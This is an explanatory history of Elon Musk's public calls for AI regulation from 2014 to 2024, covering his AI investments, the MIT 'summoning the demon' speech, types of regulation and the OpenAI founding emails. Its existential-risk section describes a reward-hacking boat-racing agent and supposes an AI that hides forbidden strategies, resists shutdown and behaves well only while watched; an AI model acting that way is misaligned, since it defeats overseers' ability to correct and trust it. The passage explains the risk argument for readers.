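# Elon Musk's public advocacy for AI regulation, 2014 to 2024

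## Musk's position in the AI industry and the main kinds of AI regulation

Between 2014 and 2024 Elon Musk, the chief executive of the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, campaigned publicly for governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). He told students, US governors, senators, heads of government and his followers online that advanced AI could destroy civilisation. His proposals changed from one occasion to the next, ranging from a public body that would study the industry to a halt in training the most powerful systems. Throughout that decade he was also an investor, founder or employer in the AI industry, so his warnings have always raised questions about his motives.

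### Musk's stakes in AI companies, 2012 to 2026

Musk's fear of AI and his first investment in it both came from a conversation with Demis Hassabis at a conference in 2012, according to his biographer Isaacson (2023) in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*. Hassabis had co-founded DeepMind, a company that wanted to build computers that could learn to think like people. Musk told him that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness through a world war or an asteroid strike, and Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of dangers. Musk then invested $5 million in DeepMind as a way to monitor it. When he heard at the end of 2013 that Google meant to buy the company, he and a friend, Luke Nosek, tried but failed to raise the money to prevent the sale. Google announced the purchase in January 2014. Its co-founder Larry Page agreed to create a "safety council" with Musk as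 a member, but it met only once, at SpaceX, and Musk decided it was worthless. Much of this account comes from Musk, though Isaacson also spoke to Hassabis about how the two men met.

In March 2014 Musk joined Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and others in a $40 million funding round for Vicarious, a firm that hoped to reproduce part of the human brain in software, according to The Register's *Zuckerberg, Musk and Fake Steve Jobs invest in secretive AI firm* (2014). That June he told the television channel CNBC that he had not made both investments for a return and liked to "keep an eye on what's going on with artificial intelligence", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk*. Five million dollars was a small sum for a man of his wealth, which is consistent with his explanation but does not prove it. He also supported organisations that study the dangers of AI. In 2015 he gave $10 million to the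 Future of Life Institute, a think tank on existential risks, according to Metz's *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018), and he joined the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge.

Tesla gave Musk a much larger commercial interest in AI. Its Autopilot system controls a car's speed and steering while the driver keeps watch. Tesla released it in October 2015, according to *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), an investigation report by the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Musk was recruiting for this kind of work while warning about AI. Metz describes a dinner in November 2014 at which Musk told Zuckerberg and several Facebook researchers that the technology was dangerous. A few weeks later he phoned one of the guests, Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and asked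 for the names of researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars. There is little or no contradiction in this, because software that keeps a car in its lane is very different from a machine that can outthink people.

In December 2015 Musk helped found OpenAI, a private response to a danger he had not persuaded the government to act on. OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit research company, with Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs and $1 billion in total commitments from its funders. Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*, put Musk's own contribution at about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017.

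Musk's departure from OpenAI's board became public in February 2018, and *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group* (Huddleston, 2018) reported it on the 21st. OpenAI said that Tesla was turning to AI itself and that his leaving would remove a future conflict of interest. That explanation was incomplete. Isaacson writes that Musk had tried to fold OpenAI into Tesla and that the OpenAI team refused. OpenAI (2024) added that he had demanded a majority of the shares and full control of a planned for-profit company, but by then it was fighting Musk in court and had reason to choose its emails selectively. Musk testified in 2026 that he had wanted a majority at first, and that later shareholders would have diluted it.

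For the next five years Musk had AI teams at Tesla, which was also developing a humanoid robot, and at Neuralink, which makes implants to connect brains to computers, but he had no chatbot or general-purpose model to sell. In 2023 he started xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. OpenAI dates xAI's start to March, the month Musk also signed a public letter asking for a pause in AI training. That same month, he told Isaacson he was starting an AI company because he needed to focus on making AI safe.

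xAI took over X, the former Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX took over xAI on 2 February 2026. Both dates come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for the company's first public sale of shares, under which Musk would keep enough votes to decide any matter that needs shareholder approval. Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, reported the purchase on the day. The name has since changed more than once. Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, reported that the business, by then SpaceXAI, would become SpaceXSI, after President Donald Trump called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence". It was plain xAI during the years of Musk's advocacy.

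These dates determine which companies a rule would have affected. Much of the debate about regulation concerns frontier models. A model is the trained program inside a product such as a chatbot, and a frontier model is one of the most capable of its time, usually the most expensive to train. The label shifts as the technology improves, so GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was a frontier model then but is not one now. Between Musk's exit from OpenAI and the founding of xAI, strict rules for frontier models would have had very little effect on his companies. After that, they could have applied to xAI. But xAI started far behind OpenAI in chatbots, as Musk admitted to Isaacson, and a rule that slowed the leaders might have helped it catch up.

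### Existential risk and the problem of control

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent collapse of civilisation, so a terrible war from which the survivors could rebuild would not qualify. Metz summarises Musk's fear as the thought that machines smarter than humans could turn against us, but the argument does not depend on machines hating us. Metz describes a small example of how the problem starts. OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing video game and encouraged it to win as many points as it could. The system won points while spinning in circles, hitting stone walls and ramming other boats, because its makers had wanted a good race but rewarded points. In a game this is harmless, since people can see the boat spinning and change the scoring. The danger is greater if a system plans better than its supervisors and they give it a company's money to invest,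 with profit as the score. It may find ways to make a profit that the owners would forbid if they understood them, and they may not understand them. It may also work out that it will make no more profit once somebody switches it off, which would give it a reason to prevent that and to behave well for as long as anyone is checking. Engineers usually make machines safe by letting early versions fail and then repairing them, but this fails if the machine can stop the repair.

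Many AI researchers rejected this. At a conference in March 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks told Sam Harris, a writer who shared Musk's concern, "This is something you have made up", and implied that nobody could prove the claim right or wrong. Oren Etzioni, who then headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said at the same event that existing systems were too limited to justify the worry, and that among AI scientists it was "very much a fringe argument". Hassabis also thought Musk's views were extreme, but he wanted to use the calm years to prepare. Etzioni's objection has weakened as systems have become more capable. Brooks's is harder to dismiss, because the boat example shows that a system can score well without doing what its designers wanted, but not that a more capable system would defeat people who tried to correct it.

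Whether one accepts the argument affects when regulation should come. Safety law is often reactive, meaning governments write it after people have been hurt. Proactive regulation is written before a technology has done serious harm. It is the only kind that could help with an existential risk, because nobody would be left to learn from the accident.

### Five kinds of regulation, from weakest to strongest

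Even proactive regulation can be light or severe. A person who says "I support AI regulation" may mean anything in the table below.

| Kind of regulation | What an AI company would have to do | What happens if officials dislike what they find |
|---|---|---|
| Information-gathering | Tell a public body what it is training and what its own safety tests found | Officials can warn the public, and the company can still release the model |
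| Outside testing | Let people from outside the company examine the model | The examiners report their results, and the company can still release the model |
| Duties backed by liability | Take reasonable or specified precautions | A court can make the company pay, usually after the harm |
| Licensing or approval before release | Get permission first | Officials refuse, and the model stays inside the company |
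| Mandatory pause | Stop training models above a stated level of capability | Training has already stopped, whatever the merits of a particular model |

A proposal for "oversight" or an "agency" could give officials the power to question companies or the power to block their actions. To tell which, readers can check what officials could do if a company refused to comply.

Voluntary promises are weaker than even the lightest regulation, because a company that breaks one has broken no law. They can still save lives. In March 2016, US regulators announced that 20 carmakers, which together held 99 percent of the US market, had committed to making automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all new cars by September 2022. Google's safety council was also a private arrangement, and nothing required it to meet more than once.

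**Information-gathering** gives officials a legal right to answers. In May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. NHTSA investigated, using subpoenas to get data logs and images from this and other crashes. It also sent Tesla a "Special Order" asking which kinds of misuse the company had considered when designing the system. The agency learned that Tesla's engineers had considered drivers who stopped paying attention or fell asleep. It identified no defect and closed the case in January 2017. NHTSA has stronger powers, but its demands for information did not by themselves oblige Tesla to change the car.

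With **outside testing**, officials no longer have to rely on the company's account. After the Florida crash, NHTSA tested a Model S and a comparable Mercedes on a track. Both cars avoided a collision in most of the tests in which they came up behind another vehicle, but neither responded effectively to a target crossing its path, the situation in the Florida crash. The agency also permanently runs the New Car Assessment Program, which has tested collision-warning systems since the 2010 model year. A poor result may put buyers off, but the manufacturer can still sell the car. The AI equivalent is pre-release review, in which someone outside the company examines a model before the public can use it. This is outside testing if the reviewer can only report, but it becomes a form of approval, a far stronger measure, if the reviewer can block the release.

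**Duties backed by liability** let a company decide whether to sell a product but make it pay damages if it has been careless. In 2019 a driver in Key Largo, Florida, bent down to look for his phone and drove his Autopilot-equipped Model S through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend. Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame, but in August 2025 a jury found the company 33 percent responsible. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that a judge had refused to overturn the $243 million verdict, which included $200 million in punitive damages. The threat of such damages can make a company careful in advance, and a statute can strengthen that threat by specifying precautions, such as a written safety plan. But liability can be slow, as this case took more than six years to reach a verdict, and it is weakest against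 the most extreme harms, because no court could collect damages after the end of civilisation.

**Licensing or approval before release** puts the burden of proof on the company. A drug maker may not sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it, based on trial evidence that it is safe and effective. Airliners need a design certificate before they carry passengers, and their pilots need licences, so approval can apply to a product or to its operator. American car regulation mostly does not require approval before sale. Tesla could put Autopilot on the road in 2015 without federal approval and then alter it with over-the-air updates, and NHTSA examined it after someone had died. Requiring approval delays useful products as well as dangerous ones, and large companies can afford the paperwork more easily than small ones. That advantage can lead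 to regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the companies it is meant to control.

A **mandatory pause** temporarily stops AI development. The closest familiar example is the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft in March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people, and lifted the order in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the design and the agency had set new pilot training. An AI pause would go further because it would apply to every developer above the threshold, including those whose models had harmed nobody. It would also stop the training of new models, while the grounding only stopped finished aircraft from flying. Before ending the pause, the government would have to decide what counted as proof that training was safe to resume, whereas the FAA knew which faults Boeing had to fix.

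## The 2014 warning at MIT: "summoning the demon"

Musk called for AI regulation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in October 2014, but his call fits none of these five kinds because he did not say what the regulators would do. He spent one sentence of a short answer on it. In the next sentence he compared building AI to summoning a demon, which is the part most people remember.

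Musk gave the warning on Friday 24 October 2014, at a symposium for the centenary of MIT's aeronautics and astronautics department. The head of the department interviewed him on stage, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Elon Musk Interviewed at MIT Centennial Celebration, October 2014*, and they talked mostly about rockets, Mars and Tesla's cars. An audience member asked whether Musk planned to enter the field of AI, what he thought of it in general, and whether it was close to being ready. The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’* has a transcript of the exchange, which starts 1 hour, 7 minutes and 20 seconds into the video.

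Musk began by saying that people should be very careful with AI, and that if he had to guess at "our biggest existential threat", it was probably that. He said he was "increasingly inclined to think that there should be some regulatory oversight", perhaps "at the national and international level", to stop people from doing something very foolish. He then said, "With artificial intelligence we’re summoning the demon." He reminded the audience of stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, and told them that it doesn't work out. The questioner asked if this meant that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would not be going to Mars. Musk replied that HAL was a puppy dog compared with what he had in mind.

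Musk never said whether he planned to enter the field, but fourteen months later he helped found OpenAI. He hedged nearly everything except the demon comparison. He presented the threat as a guess and said he was "inclined" to favour oversight, "maybe" at two levels of government.

### Who was "increasingly inclined"?

Some reports quote the sentence on regulation differently. In The Register's *UNCHAINING DEMONS which might DESTROY HUMANITY*, Musk says "Increasingly scientists think there should be some regulatory oversight". In that version, he would be reporting scientists' opinion, which he might not share.

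The Register's version is almost certainly a mistake. The Daily Dot, CSER and Salon's *We're summoning the demon* all have "I'm increasingly inclined", but their transcripts are so alike that they count as one source, and both The Daily Dot and Salon credit the technology site TechCrunch. Miriam Kramer, who covered the event for Live Science, also has "I'm increasingly inclined". She probably made her own transcript, because her wording differs from TechCrunch's in small ways (Musk says "if I were to guess" where TechCrunch has "if I had to guess"). *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014), a TIME article that credits the Washington Post, has the same wording of the demon passage as The Register, so the error may have started at the Post. "Inclined to" and "scientists" sound similar enough on a recording for a typist to confuse them. When The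 Register quoted the speech again, in *AI bots will kill us all!* (2017), it had "I'm increasingly inclined to think".

The opinion was Musk's own, but it was vague, and reporters added details he had not mentioned. Salon wrote that he had suggested "strict regulations", Vice a regulatory body, and Kedmey an international regulatory framework. His description would have fit an office that collected information from AI companies or an agency that could forbid them to build anything. He also did not explain why governments should act before anybody had been hurt, an argument he made at length to US governors in 2017.

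### The demon and Bostrom's book

Musk's comparison is about overconfidence. The man in the story knows that demons are dangerous and brings holy water to control one. He takes his own confidence as evidence that the holy water will work, and discovers his mistake only after he has summoned the demon. In the comparison, AI companies are the summoners and their safety measures are the holy water.

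The demon comparison has some large gaps as an argument. It doesn't explain why an AI would do harm, because a computer program isn't inherently wicked as a demon is. Musk had offered a reason two weeks earlier, which Geier (2014) reported on 9 October in *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*. Musk was worried about a machine capable of "recursive self-improvement", or repeatedly redesigning itself to be better. If its "utility function", the measure of success it tries to increase, was detrimental to humanity, the effect would be very bad. Geier's headline suggests how this could happen. A very powerful system whose only aim was to eliminate spam might, without any malice, eliminate people because they write it.

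Taken literally, the story also supports a ban on advanced AI much better than it supports "some regulatory oversight", because there is little point in supervising the man with the pentagram if the demon always gets loose. Musk did not ask for a ban in 2014. He also left out the reasons for building AI, such as better medicine or safer cars, which a regulator would have to weigh against the danger.

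Much of his reasoning resembles that of Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. On 2 August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's new book, *Superintelligence*, on Twitter and wrote, "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." In another post that August he hoped that humans were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but added that this was "increasingly probable". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main software, so Musk was suggesting that humans might exist only to start up their replacement. An article from The Independent, reproduced by the Oxford Martin School, quotes both posts.

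TechNewsWorld's *Elon Musk Calls for Preventive AI Demon Wrangling* traced his warnings to a 2012 paper by Bostrom and summarised its two main ideas. The orthogonality thesis holds that a machine can be extremely intelligent and have almost any final goal, so we can't assume that a clever machine will also be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that intelligent agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue similar intermediate ones, because some things, like money for humans, are useful for many purposes. In its report on the MIT speech, Vice quoted the phrase "extinction by side-effect", which Bostrom's colleague Daniel Dewey used for what could happen to people who got in such a machine's way.

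Bostrom seems to have given Musk arguments for a fear he already had. Musk's conversation with Hassabis was in 2012, and in June 2014, two months before he recommended the book, he told CNBC that he saw "potentially a dangerous outcome" in AI. TechNewsWorld offered no evidence that the 2012 paper prompted his concern.

### The deleted Edge comment

Three weeks after the speech, Musk predicted when the danger would arrive. Edge, a website where scientists and writers discuss ideas, had published "The Myth of AI", a conversation with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. MIRI (2014), an institute that works on the control of advanced AI, described it as partly a response to remarks by Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. According to Gizmodo's *The Myth of AI Is More Harmful Than AI Itself*, Lanier thought the real harm came from a mythology around AI, which brought religious thinking into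 a technical field.

A comment from Musk appeared below the piece and soon disappeared. SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* has the fullest text. Musk wrote that progress in AI, by which he did not mean narrow AI that does one kind of task, was "incredibly fast", and that people with no direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast. He put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" in "the five year timeframe", or "10 years at most". He granted that the leading companies had taken great steps to ensure safety and believed they could control digital superintelligences and keep bad ones from escaping into the internet, but wrote that this "remains to be seen". The comment repeats the warning of the demon story in plain language, but more carefully, because it allows that the companies might be right about keeping control.

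Some readers doubted that Musk had written the comment. In *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a LessWrong discussion, one suspected a crank using his name. His spokespeople confirmed that the words were his, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*. He had sent them to Edge's founder, John Brockman, in an email that he did not mean for publication. Benson (2014), in *Elon Musk thinks robots could turn on us*, wrote that Brockman took the comment down, but a visitor had already posted a screenshot to Reddit. Bustle was therefore wrong to say that Musk had posted it from his own account and then deleted it. This matters for judging his sincerity, because someone who only wanted attention would have had less reason to write privately. But Brockman was a publisher, and Musk was planning a longer blog post on the subject, according to Bednar.

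Musk did not define "seriously dangerous", so whether the forecast came true depends on what the phrase means. He had excluded narrow AI and had written about superintelligences getting loose, so a fair test is whether a general-purpose AI had put large numbers of people in serious danger by November 2019, or by November 2024 at the latest. One member of LessWrong would have counted the loss of a tenth of all jobs, or software that could beat the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, but that test is less fair because the forecast was almost certain to pass it.

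By November 2019 nothing of the kind had happened. Progress had been fast, as Musk said it would be. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the best Go player of the previous decade, when even top researchers had expected to wait about ten more years for such a machine, according to Metz. But AlphaGo could only play Go. AI had also played a part in people's deaths, some of them in Teslas. Ryan Calo, who works on robotics policy at the University of Washington, had himself called for an oversight commission. In Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk's Freak-Out Over Killer Robots Distracts from Our Real AI Problems*, he said it was "always interesting" to hear Musk talk about AI killing us after a person had died in a self-driving car Musk built. Calo had a point about Musk's priorities, but Autopilot is narrow AI, so those deaths don't make his forecast correct.

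Five years later, Musk's warning looked more accurate about the speed of AI progress, but not about its danger. GPT-4 and its rivals could write essays, answer questions on most subjects and produce working computer code, a range no program of 2014 came close to. Many experts had been vague about when to expect such abilities. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) described a survey in which the most-cited AI scientists expected machines that could do most human jobs at some point this century, but thought it very hard to say when. By November 2024, however, no AI had escaped human control and caused a disaster.

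In 2024 Musk still described the danger as lying in the future. In April he guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025, though Fortune (2024) cautioned that his forecasts are often premature. That October, almost exactly ten years after the MIT speech and while he was raising billions of dollars for xAI, he told an audience in Riyadh that AI was "most likely going to be great". He put the chance that it "goes bad" at 10 to 20 percent (Fortune, 2024).

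Musk's forecast was wrong on any reading that can be tested. If he meant only that there was a risk, which can be real even if nothing happens, then "10 years at most" means very little, because no outcome could count against it. The failed forecast gives people a reason to discount the next date he offers, but it doesn't refute the case for regulation, which depends on whether the danger is real and not on whether it arrived by 2024.

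### Researchers' replies and the missing regulation

In the autumn of 2014, many AI researchers disagreed with Musk more about timing than principle. Computerworld interviewed several of them for a report that a blog reposted as *elon musk's fears not completely crazy?* (2014). Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, called the danger remote but thought the concern valid. If anyone came close to building such machines, he said, "we should absolutely stop and figure out what we're doing". This was a stronger proposal than Musk's. Stuart Russell of Berkeley said dozens of people had made the same underlying point since the 1960s, and compared controlling AI to containing a fusion reaction. Sonia Chernova, a roboticist at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, disagreed with Musk and thought researchers were very far from building a machine that could reason.

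Chernova was probably closer to the majority view. According to The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines*, most full-time AI researchers thought such fears were premature. A common joke compared them to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Daniela Rus, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, said the subject rarely came up.

Oren Etzioni's *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014) made a more fundamental objection, that people like Musk confuse intelligence with autonomy by assuming that a smart computer will create its own goals and have a will of its own. This argument is strong against the image of a demon, which has a will of its own, but weaker against the mechanism Musk had described two weeks before the MIT speech, in which people supply the goal and the machine pursues it too well. People may also give a machine autonomy on purpose, because a system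 that can act without constant instructions is more useful.

In 2015, Edward Moore Geist of Stanford responded to both Musk's demon warning and his call for regulation, which was unusual. Geist wrote that the claim that machines could gain "demonic powers" was extraordinary and required extraordinary evidence. But in a passage excerpted in Slashdot's *Answering Elon Musk On the Dangers of Artificial Intelligence*, he agreed with Bostrom and Musk that it was time to take the policy questions seriously.

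Musk's call for regulation was already getting less attention than his remark about the demon. In the first days after the speech, most news reports mentioned oversight somewhere in the text, including those by Fox News, Silicon Republic and Digital Trends, in *Elon Musk warns MIT students against ‘summoning the demon’ of AI*. But the headlines focused on the threat, as in HotHardware's *Could It Be SATAN?!* and IBTimes's *Forget Islamist Militants Or Ebola*. TechNewsWorld opened its article with the call for oversight but put the demon in the headline. The Independent quoted Musk's answer at length but cut the sentence on oversight from the middle without marking the omission.

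Musk gave journalists a vivid story about a demon and one vague sentence about policy, so an editor with room for only one of them would choose the story.

When the Edge comment sent reporters back to the MIT speech in mid-November, SlashGear, Benson and Bednar all mentioned the existential threat and the demon but not Musk's call for oversight. Later writers mostly did the same. Fortune (2015) mentioned only the demon, while TimesLIVE's *The real threat computers pose is artificial stupidity, not intelligence* (2015) and Leaf (2017), in *Elon Musk Fears A.I*, mentioned the demon and the threat. Exceptions included The Register in 2017 and a magazine article excerpted in ArtsJournal's *Why Elon Musk And Other Big Thinkers Are Worried*, which noted that regulation was anathema to Silicon Valley. In June 2018, Metz wrote a long history of Musk's quarrel with Zuckerberg over AI that covered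 the August post, the dinner, the donation and OpenAI, but not Musk's call for regulation.

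## 2015: an unpublished letter on regulation and a meeting with President Obama

Some of Musk's work on regulation in 2015 was not public at the time. In May he met President Barack Obama and, by his own account, urged him to regulate AI. In June he agreed to a plan from Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator (YC), to hold back a letter on regulation until their AI laboratory was running. The emails about the letter became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

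### Altman's emails

On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that YC start a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which some kind of nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn what they might at a start-up. He added, "Obviously we'd comply with/aggressively support all regulation." Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation". The newsletter Internal Tech Emails, which reprints messages from court cases, published the exchange in its issue *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

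Altman's promise required little of him, because there were no rules for advanced AI to comply with. Supporting whatever a government comes up with is also much easier than making a proposal yourself.

On 24 June he sent a fuller plan. The lab would start with seven to ten people in a spare YC building in Mountain View and try to create the first general AI. Five people would govern it: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates of Microsoft, Pierre Omidyar of eBay and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and the five would decide what that meant in unclear cases.

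Near the end, Altman turned to "the regulation letter". He thought they should wait until the lab was under way, then release the letter with a message saying that, now that they were starting the lab, he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed for safety. He told Musk he was "happy to leave you off as a signatory", and he suspected that more people would support the letter once it was out. Musk replied that night, "Agree on all."

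Altman did not explain what the letter was, so Musk must already have known about it. Musk may have asked earlier for his name to be left off, or Altman may have been offering him a way to avoid signing. Musk had already given his opinion publicly at MIT, so he wasn't hiding it, but his signature might well have brought his "demon" remark back into the headlines. His reply, "Agree on all", answered a long email that also covered staff, governance and pay. It shows that he accepted the delay, but not how much he cared about the letter.

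### What the letter might have asked for

The emails do not include the letter's text. The best guide to it is Altman's blog post *Machine intelligence, part 2*, in which he made his own case for regulation. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) dates the post to the first week of March 2015. Altman wrote that the US government and all other governments should regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence. He wanted a new agency to do it because he thought the government had lost the technology industry's trust.

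His proposals went much further than Musk's one sentence at MIT:

- Regulators would look for groups anywhere in the world that seemed to be training a very capable system. Companies would periodically show them what their systems could do, but would not have to reveal their methods.
- Past a certain point in development, the law could require precautions. Altman's examples were computers with no connection to any network, human approval for each round of a program's self-improvement, and code reviews by outsiders.
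- The first superhuman system would have to follow built-in rules. It could not harm humanity, and it would watch for other such systems without acting against them. Otherwise it would have no effect on the world.
- Groups that complied would get generous research funding, especially for work on safety.

Altman also wanted a longer-term plan for how people would live alongside such machines. Of the five kinds of regulation, his proposal combines information-gathering with specified precautions and some outside testing. Requiring human approval at each round comes close to licensing, although he did not say whether the approver would work for the government or the company. He expected the law to work largely through funding, since most venture investors and large companies don't want to break major laws.

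Altman doubted that the precautions would stop anything except accidental errors, and he admitted that nobody yet knew how to build the rules into a machine. The third proposal would therefore have made an unsolved research problem a legal requirement, and enforcing it in 2015 would have amounted to a ban.

The post is better evidence of Altman's views than of Musk's. Musk was not among the seven people Altman thanked for reading drafts. VentureBeat's *Why Y Combinator's Sam Altman thinks AI needs regulation* connected the post to recent comments by Musk and Gates, but only as part of the same public discussion. A letter that needed many signatures would probably have been shorter and vaguer than the post.

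Altman had planned to publish the letter separately, after OpenAI's launch, but he seems never to have done so. In December 2015 he and Musk exchanged drafts of the opening paragraphs of the launch announcement, and neither draft mentioned regulation. Musk wrote that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent, and a call for government control would have been a poor way to recruit researchers, most of whom thought fears about AI were premature.

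The founders did discuss a private substitute for regulation. In November Altman told Musk that the lab's bylaws would require the board's consent before it released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. This resembles approval before release, except that the lab's own board would give the approval and no official could step in if the board made a mistake.

### Build a safer competitor first, ask for rules later

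Altman's plan makes sense if he is right that nobody can stop AI and that a great deal depends on which superhuman system comes first. In that case, having a careful lab in the lead would matter more than a law that merely slowed everyone down. The letter would also carry more weight if Musk and Altman had founded a leading lab, because they would be asking the government to restrict their own work and not just other people's.

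But by the time founders with a lab are ready to ask for rules, they also have staff, donors and a position in a race to lose, and they may come to prefer rules that mainly hurt their rivals. Altman's blog post shows how easily this could happen. He wrote that ideal regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", so somebody would have to decide who the good guys are. The founders of a lab meant to be safer than Google would naturally count it among them, and under his proposals it could also have received public money. The proposals therefore carried a risk of regulatory capture, though there is no sign that Altman was planning this in March, more than two months before he suggested the lab to Musk.

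OpenAI was soon absorbed in competing with DeepMind. In February 2016 Musk told OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that they would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". Someone who feels that far behind has little reason to campaign for rules that would slow his own side. The message does not show that Musk had stopped caring about safety, because he feared what DeepMind would do if it won.

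It was also debatable whether the competitor would be safer. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that giving AI research away, as OpenAI intended, might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, replied that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. Musk agreed.

Waiting to ask for regulation made more sense on Altman's timeline than on Musk's. Altman thought superhuman AI was probably decades away, so waiting a year or two for the lab would make little difference. Musk had forecast serious danger within five to ten years. If he believed that, he was agreeing to spend a good part of that time on a start-up before asking for any rules.

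### The Future of Life Institute gift

In 2015, Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a third approach alongside regulation and building a lab. The institute had a new research programme on beneficial AI. *Gates & Musk discuss AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reports that Gates called the programme "absolutely fantastic" in a conversation with Musk that spring.

Funding research is not regulation, because it places no duty on any company, but regulators would need the results. Altman had proposed safety rules that no engineer knew how to implement, and an agency cannot require safeguards that don't exist. Research could produce those safeguards, although a lab in a hurry could still ignore them.

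The gift also supported an organisation that could bring rival researchers together. In January 2017 the institute held a private meeting at Asilomar in California, where geneticists had met in 1975 to discuss whether their work could harm the world. According to Metz, the guests included LeCun, Hassabis, Bostrom, Etzioni and Musk. When someone asked how society could best live alongside superintelligence, Musk said that people needed a direct connection between their brains and their machines. A few months later he unveiled Neuralink. The institute later took up campaigning, and in March 2023 it organised the open letter whose signatories asked for a pause.

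### The meeting with Obama

Musk described his meeting with Obama publicly before he sued OpenAI. In April 2023 he wrote on Twitter that he had used his only one-on-one meeting with Obama as president "not to promote Tesla or SpaceX, but to encourage AI regulation", Fortune (2023) reported. Isaacson, who quotes only Musk about the meeting, dates it to May 2015. Musk told Isaacson that "Obama got it", but that he realised the president would not consider it important enough to act on.

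Musk told the story again under oath in April 2026, at the trial of his suit against OpenAI. Kastle FM's website reported that he said he had "spent an hour" warning Obama about AI instead of asking for favours for his company. Telecomlive's *Elon Musk’s testimony against Sam Altman in OpenAI trial* reported that he also said Obama did not think AI was good enough at the time to seem frighteningly smart.

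The accounts of the meeting differ slightly. "Obama got it" is broadly consistent with the later testimony, since a president can follow an argument and still think the danger is far off. The difference over regulation matters more. In 2023 Musk said he had encouraged it, but on the stand he said, "I really just wanted to warn him about AI", as quoted in Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*. He may have meant only that he wanted nothing for himself, but his testimony describes a warning rather than a request for regulation.

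OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, who also attacked Musk's wider record on safety, asked him whether anyone else had ever claimed that the meeting was about AI safety, and asked about press reports and White House statements, according to Lopatto and Robertson (2026), who covered the trial live. No independent account of that kind has surfaced. Isaacson relied on Musk, and presumably Musk's own lawyer did too. Savitt also asked whether Musk had ever posted on Twitter about AI regulation, and Musk did not know offhand. He had, including in his post about Obama. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

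Good independent evidence shows that the two men met. The Obama Presidential Library's *Photographs and Video of Elon Musk (22-16594-F)* lists pictures of Musk's visits to the White House on 7 April 2014 and 21 May 2015, and of a private dinner for scientific leaders on 23 March 2015. *Obama Library Releases Photos of Elon Musk With Former President* (2023) describes a one-on-one meeting in the Oval Office. In one picture, Obama holds the 18 to 24 May 2015 issue of Bloomberg Businessweek, which had a photograph of Musk as a boy on its cover. This supports Isaacson's date and rules out, as the occasion, the February 2015 dinner in San Francisco that Fortune mentioned beside Musk's post. The library does not say whether Musk saw Obama alone in 2014, so Musk's claim that this was their only private meeting remains unconfirmed.

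None of this establishes what they talked about. Obama said in an interview reposted by AIPressRoom that he started having conversations about AI "back in 2015, 2016". That fits Musk's story, but Obama could have had those conversations with many people. Futurism's *Obama*, an article on his interview with Wired, mentions a report on the future of AI that his White House published in October 2016, but nothing connects the report to Musk.

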